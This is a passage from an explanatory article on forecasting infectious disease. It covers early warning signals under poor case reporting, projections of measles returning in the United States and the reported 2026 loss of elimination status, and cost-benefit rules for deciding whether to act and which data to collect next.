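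Brett and colleagues asked whether warning signals still work when cases are poorly reported. They simulated a disease whose R0 rose from 0 to 1 over 20 years and compared it with one that did not spread between people. For each of ten signals, they calculated the probability that it rose more consistently in a randomly chosen simulation of the emerging disease than in one of the non-spreading disease. A signal that did no better than chance would score 0.5, and one that always distinguished the two would score 1.

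The mean and variance scored close to 1, even when only one case in 256 was reported, unless the reporting errors were extremely erratic. Signals based on autocorrelation did worse. In one comparison, their score dropped from 1.00 to 0.83 when reporting fell from 100% to about 5%. They also need counts that cover a period at least as long as the infection lasts. Three other signals, including skewness, were unreliable. Grouping the same cases differently can also change a signal. In measles reports from California, the trend in the variance changed when Brett and colleagues combined weekly counts into two-week or four-week totals.

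The mean and variance can rise even when R does not, but these simulations could not show this because they kept the number of imported cases constant. If imports double while R stays at 0.5, the average number of infectious people doubles, just as it would if R rose to 0.75. Better testing could also raise the mean and variance. In this theory, autocorrelation does not depend on the number of imports, so it may be the safer signal even though it scored lower. Brett and colleagues make a similar point.

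#### False alarms and later tests

Even a signal with a good score can produce many false alarms. One that scores 0.88 might catch 80% of the diseases approaching the threshold and raise a false alarm for 20% of the others. If a health agency monitors a disease in 100 places and it is approaching the threshold in five of them, the agency would get, on average, four correct alarms and 19 false ones.

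Results from other studies are mixed. A 2021 review, *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, found that papers on similar diseases disagreed, and *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, which examined COVID-19 data, calls the applicability of the signals "still debated". One difficulty with COVID-19 was that researchers have to subtract the long-term trend before they can measure fluctuations, and that trend is hard to identify when cases double within days.

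Looker, Rock and Dyson (2025) are more hopeful in *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*. They tested the signals on British data from June 2020 to December 2021, including daily cases for 315 local areas, and concluded that the signals could be a vital addition to other models. They also explain that a peak differs from the situation in the original theory because R can drop below 1 when fewer people are still susceptible, without any change in the conditions that determine whether the disease can persist. When a lockdown cuts transmission overnight, they expect no slowing down beforehand. A new variant that arrives suddenly would probably give little warning for the same reason.

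### Measles in the United States

Measles is better suited to long-range warnings because immunity in a population changes slowly. A few percentage points of immunity can also matter a lot.

Kiang, Bubar and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Reemergence of Vaccine-Eliminated Infectious Diseases*, a paper in the medical journal JAMA, used childhood vaccination rates from 2004 to 2023 to simulate the import and spread of measles and three other diseases over 25 years. They found that if vaccination rates stayed the same, measles was likely to become endemic again, or circulate permanently, within about 20 years. Popular Science's *New study* reports a projected toll of 851,300 cases, 170,200 hospitalizations and 2,550 deaths.

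Scimex's *Low vaccination rates could help eliminated diseases return* reports that with 5% more vaccination, the model projected fewer than 6,000 cases over the same period, and measles did not become endemic. So a change of about five percentage points cut projected cases by a factor of more than 140. If vaccination fell by half, measles returned in 99.8% of simulations, after an average of 4.9 years, according to Drug Topics' *Declining Childhood Vaccinations Could Increase Frequency of Infectious Disease Previously Eliminated*.

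The simple threshold formula explains most of this sensitivity. With an R0 of 17, R is 1.36 if 92% of people are immune, and an imported infection can start a large epidemic. If 97% are immune, R is 0.51, and an imported infection leads to an average of two cases, including the first. Scientific American's *See the Dramatic Consequences of Vaccination Rates Teetering on a 'Knife's Edge'* illustrates this sensitivity, but scenarios five percentage points apart can't show whether the change between them is sudden or merely steep. *COVID's collateral damage* (Thakur, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) separately simulated measles on a realistic social network of Virginia and also found that cases rose disproportionately once vaccination fell below a threshold.

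#### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out emergency vaccination campaigns, changes in behaviour during outbreaks, and unvaccinated people mixing mainly with each other (AJMC, 2025). The first two omissions probably make the projections too pessimistic, because parents near a large outbreak often have their children vaccinated, and health departments encourage them to.

The third omission could make the projections too optimistic, especially the one with more vaccination. In the earlier example, R is 0.85 when 95% of the population is immune, but this assumes that everyone mixes evenly. If a tenth of the people live in communities where only 80% are immune, and they mix only with each other, R there is 3.4. Measles could spread in those communities even though average national immunity is above the critical level.

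#### The loss of elimination status

On 17 November 2026, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. The same strain had circulated continuously for at least 12 months in each country (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026). The United States had held the status since 2000. To regain it, the country must stop the spread for 12 months (CNA, *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades*, 2026).

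By mid-November the United States had recorded more than 5,400 measles cases in 2026 and ten deaths, and measles vaccination among kindergarten children had fallen to 92.4%, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). The case count is more than three times the upper end of the Metaculus forecasters' 50% interval (1,572).

The United States lost the status about 19 months after Kiang and colleagues projected a return within two decades. This suggests that their timing was too slow, but it doesn't refute the model, because twenty years was an average over simulations that differed by chance and assumed constant vaccination rates. Losing the status also isn't quite the same as permanent circulation, since the country could still interrupt the spread. The projection was more useful for its comparison of vaccination rates than for its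 date.

### Deciding without knowing the direction

Some actions, most clearly measles vaccination, are worthwhile on both sides of the threshold. Above the threshold, vaccination can prevent an epidemic. Below it, lowering R from 0.95 to 0.90 halves the average outbreak from 20 cases to ten. With an R0 of 17, this takes an increase in immunity of only 0.3 percentage points. Kumar and Lo (2026), in *Re-emergence of vaccine-preventable diseases in the post-elimination era*, argue for concentrating such efforts on the places at greatest risk. For other diseases, expanding contact tracing before it reaches capacity and drawing up hospital staffing plans are useful whether infections rise or fall, as long as they are cheap.

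Expensive measures require a comparison between the cost of acting needlessly and the cost of failing to act. In a talk on evaluating forecasts, Bilinski (2025) compares the problem to evacuating before a storm, and gives cancelling elective surgery during an outbreak as a medical example. In the simplest case, a measure costs C and would completely prevent a loss L that occurs with probability p. Acting is worthwhile if

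p > C / L

If cancelling surgery does a fifth as much harm as an overwhelmed hospital, the hospital should cancel at any probability above 20%. CDC's "not changing" category, which starts at 25%, could then be a reason to cancel. If cancelling does 95% as much harm, even "growing" may not be enough. CDC chose its cut-offs to describe a trend, so they don't replace this comparison of harms.

The probability in the formula must be that of the loss, which can differ from the probability that R exceeds 1. Suppose hospitals in the region with 1,000 daily cases can cope with 2,000. The probability of growth is 50%, but the probability of more than 2,000 daily cases after 20 generations is 24%.

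#### When to wait

Close to the threshold, waiting often does little harm. With a generation time of five days and R at 1.05, a four-week delay raises daily cases by 31%, and by then it may be clear whether cases are rising or falling. At R = 1.25, the same delay makes daily cases 3.5 times as high. But slow growth can be misleading if contact tracing or testing is near its limit. Waiting is also dangerous when measles reaches a poorly vaccinated community.

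How much is better information worth? The table uses the 24% risk and sets the loss from overwhelmed hospitals at 100. It assumes that perfect information would arrive in time to act on it:

| Cost of the measure | Best choice now | Expected cost now | Expected cost with perfect information | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Act | 5 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 30 | Wait | 24 | 7.2 | 16.8 |
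| 90 | Wait | 24 | 21.6 | 2.4 |

Information is most useful when the decision is close. If a measure is very cheap or very expensive, a better estimate of R would rarely change what the hospital should do.

#### What to measure next

The best extra measurement reduces the largest source of error. Suppose the standard error of 0.05 in R combines 0.03 from random noise in the counts with 0.04 from possible changes in who gets tested. Independent errors combine as √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. Counting ten times as many cases in the same way would reduce the noise to about 0.01 but not the error from testing, so the total would fall only to 0.041. A random survey that cut the error from testing to 0.01 would reduce the total to 0.032. The 95% range after 20 generations would narrow from 130–6,500 to 190–4,700 with the extra cases, or to 280–3,300 with the survey.

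To tell whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking, forecasters usually gain most by adding data that don't depend on who seeks a test, such as a random survey or, if shedding and dilution are stable, wastewater measurements. A better estimate of the generation interval would help much less, because the sign of the growth rate already shows whether Rt is above or below 1. CDC notes that Rt is sensitive to this interval, but the effect is small when Rt is near 1.

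Other decisions depend on different data. To predict whether a 60% cut in transmission will end an epidemic, a forecaster needs to know how long people stay infectious. To predict a rebound after restrictions end, the forecaster needs to know how many people are immune. For measles, the most useful measurement is probably immunity in individual schools and communities.
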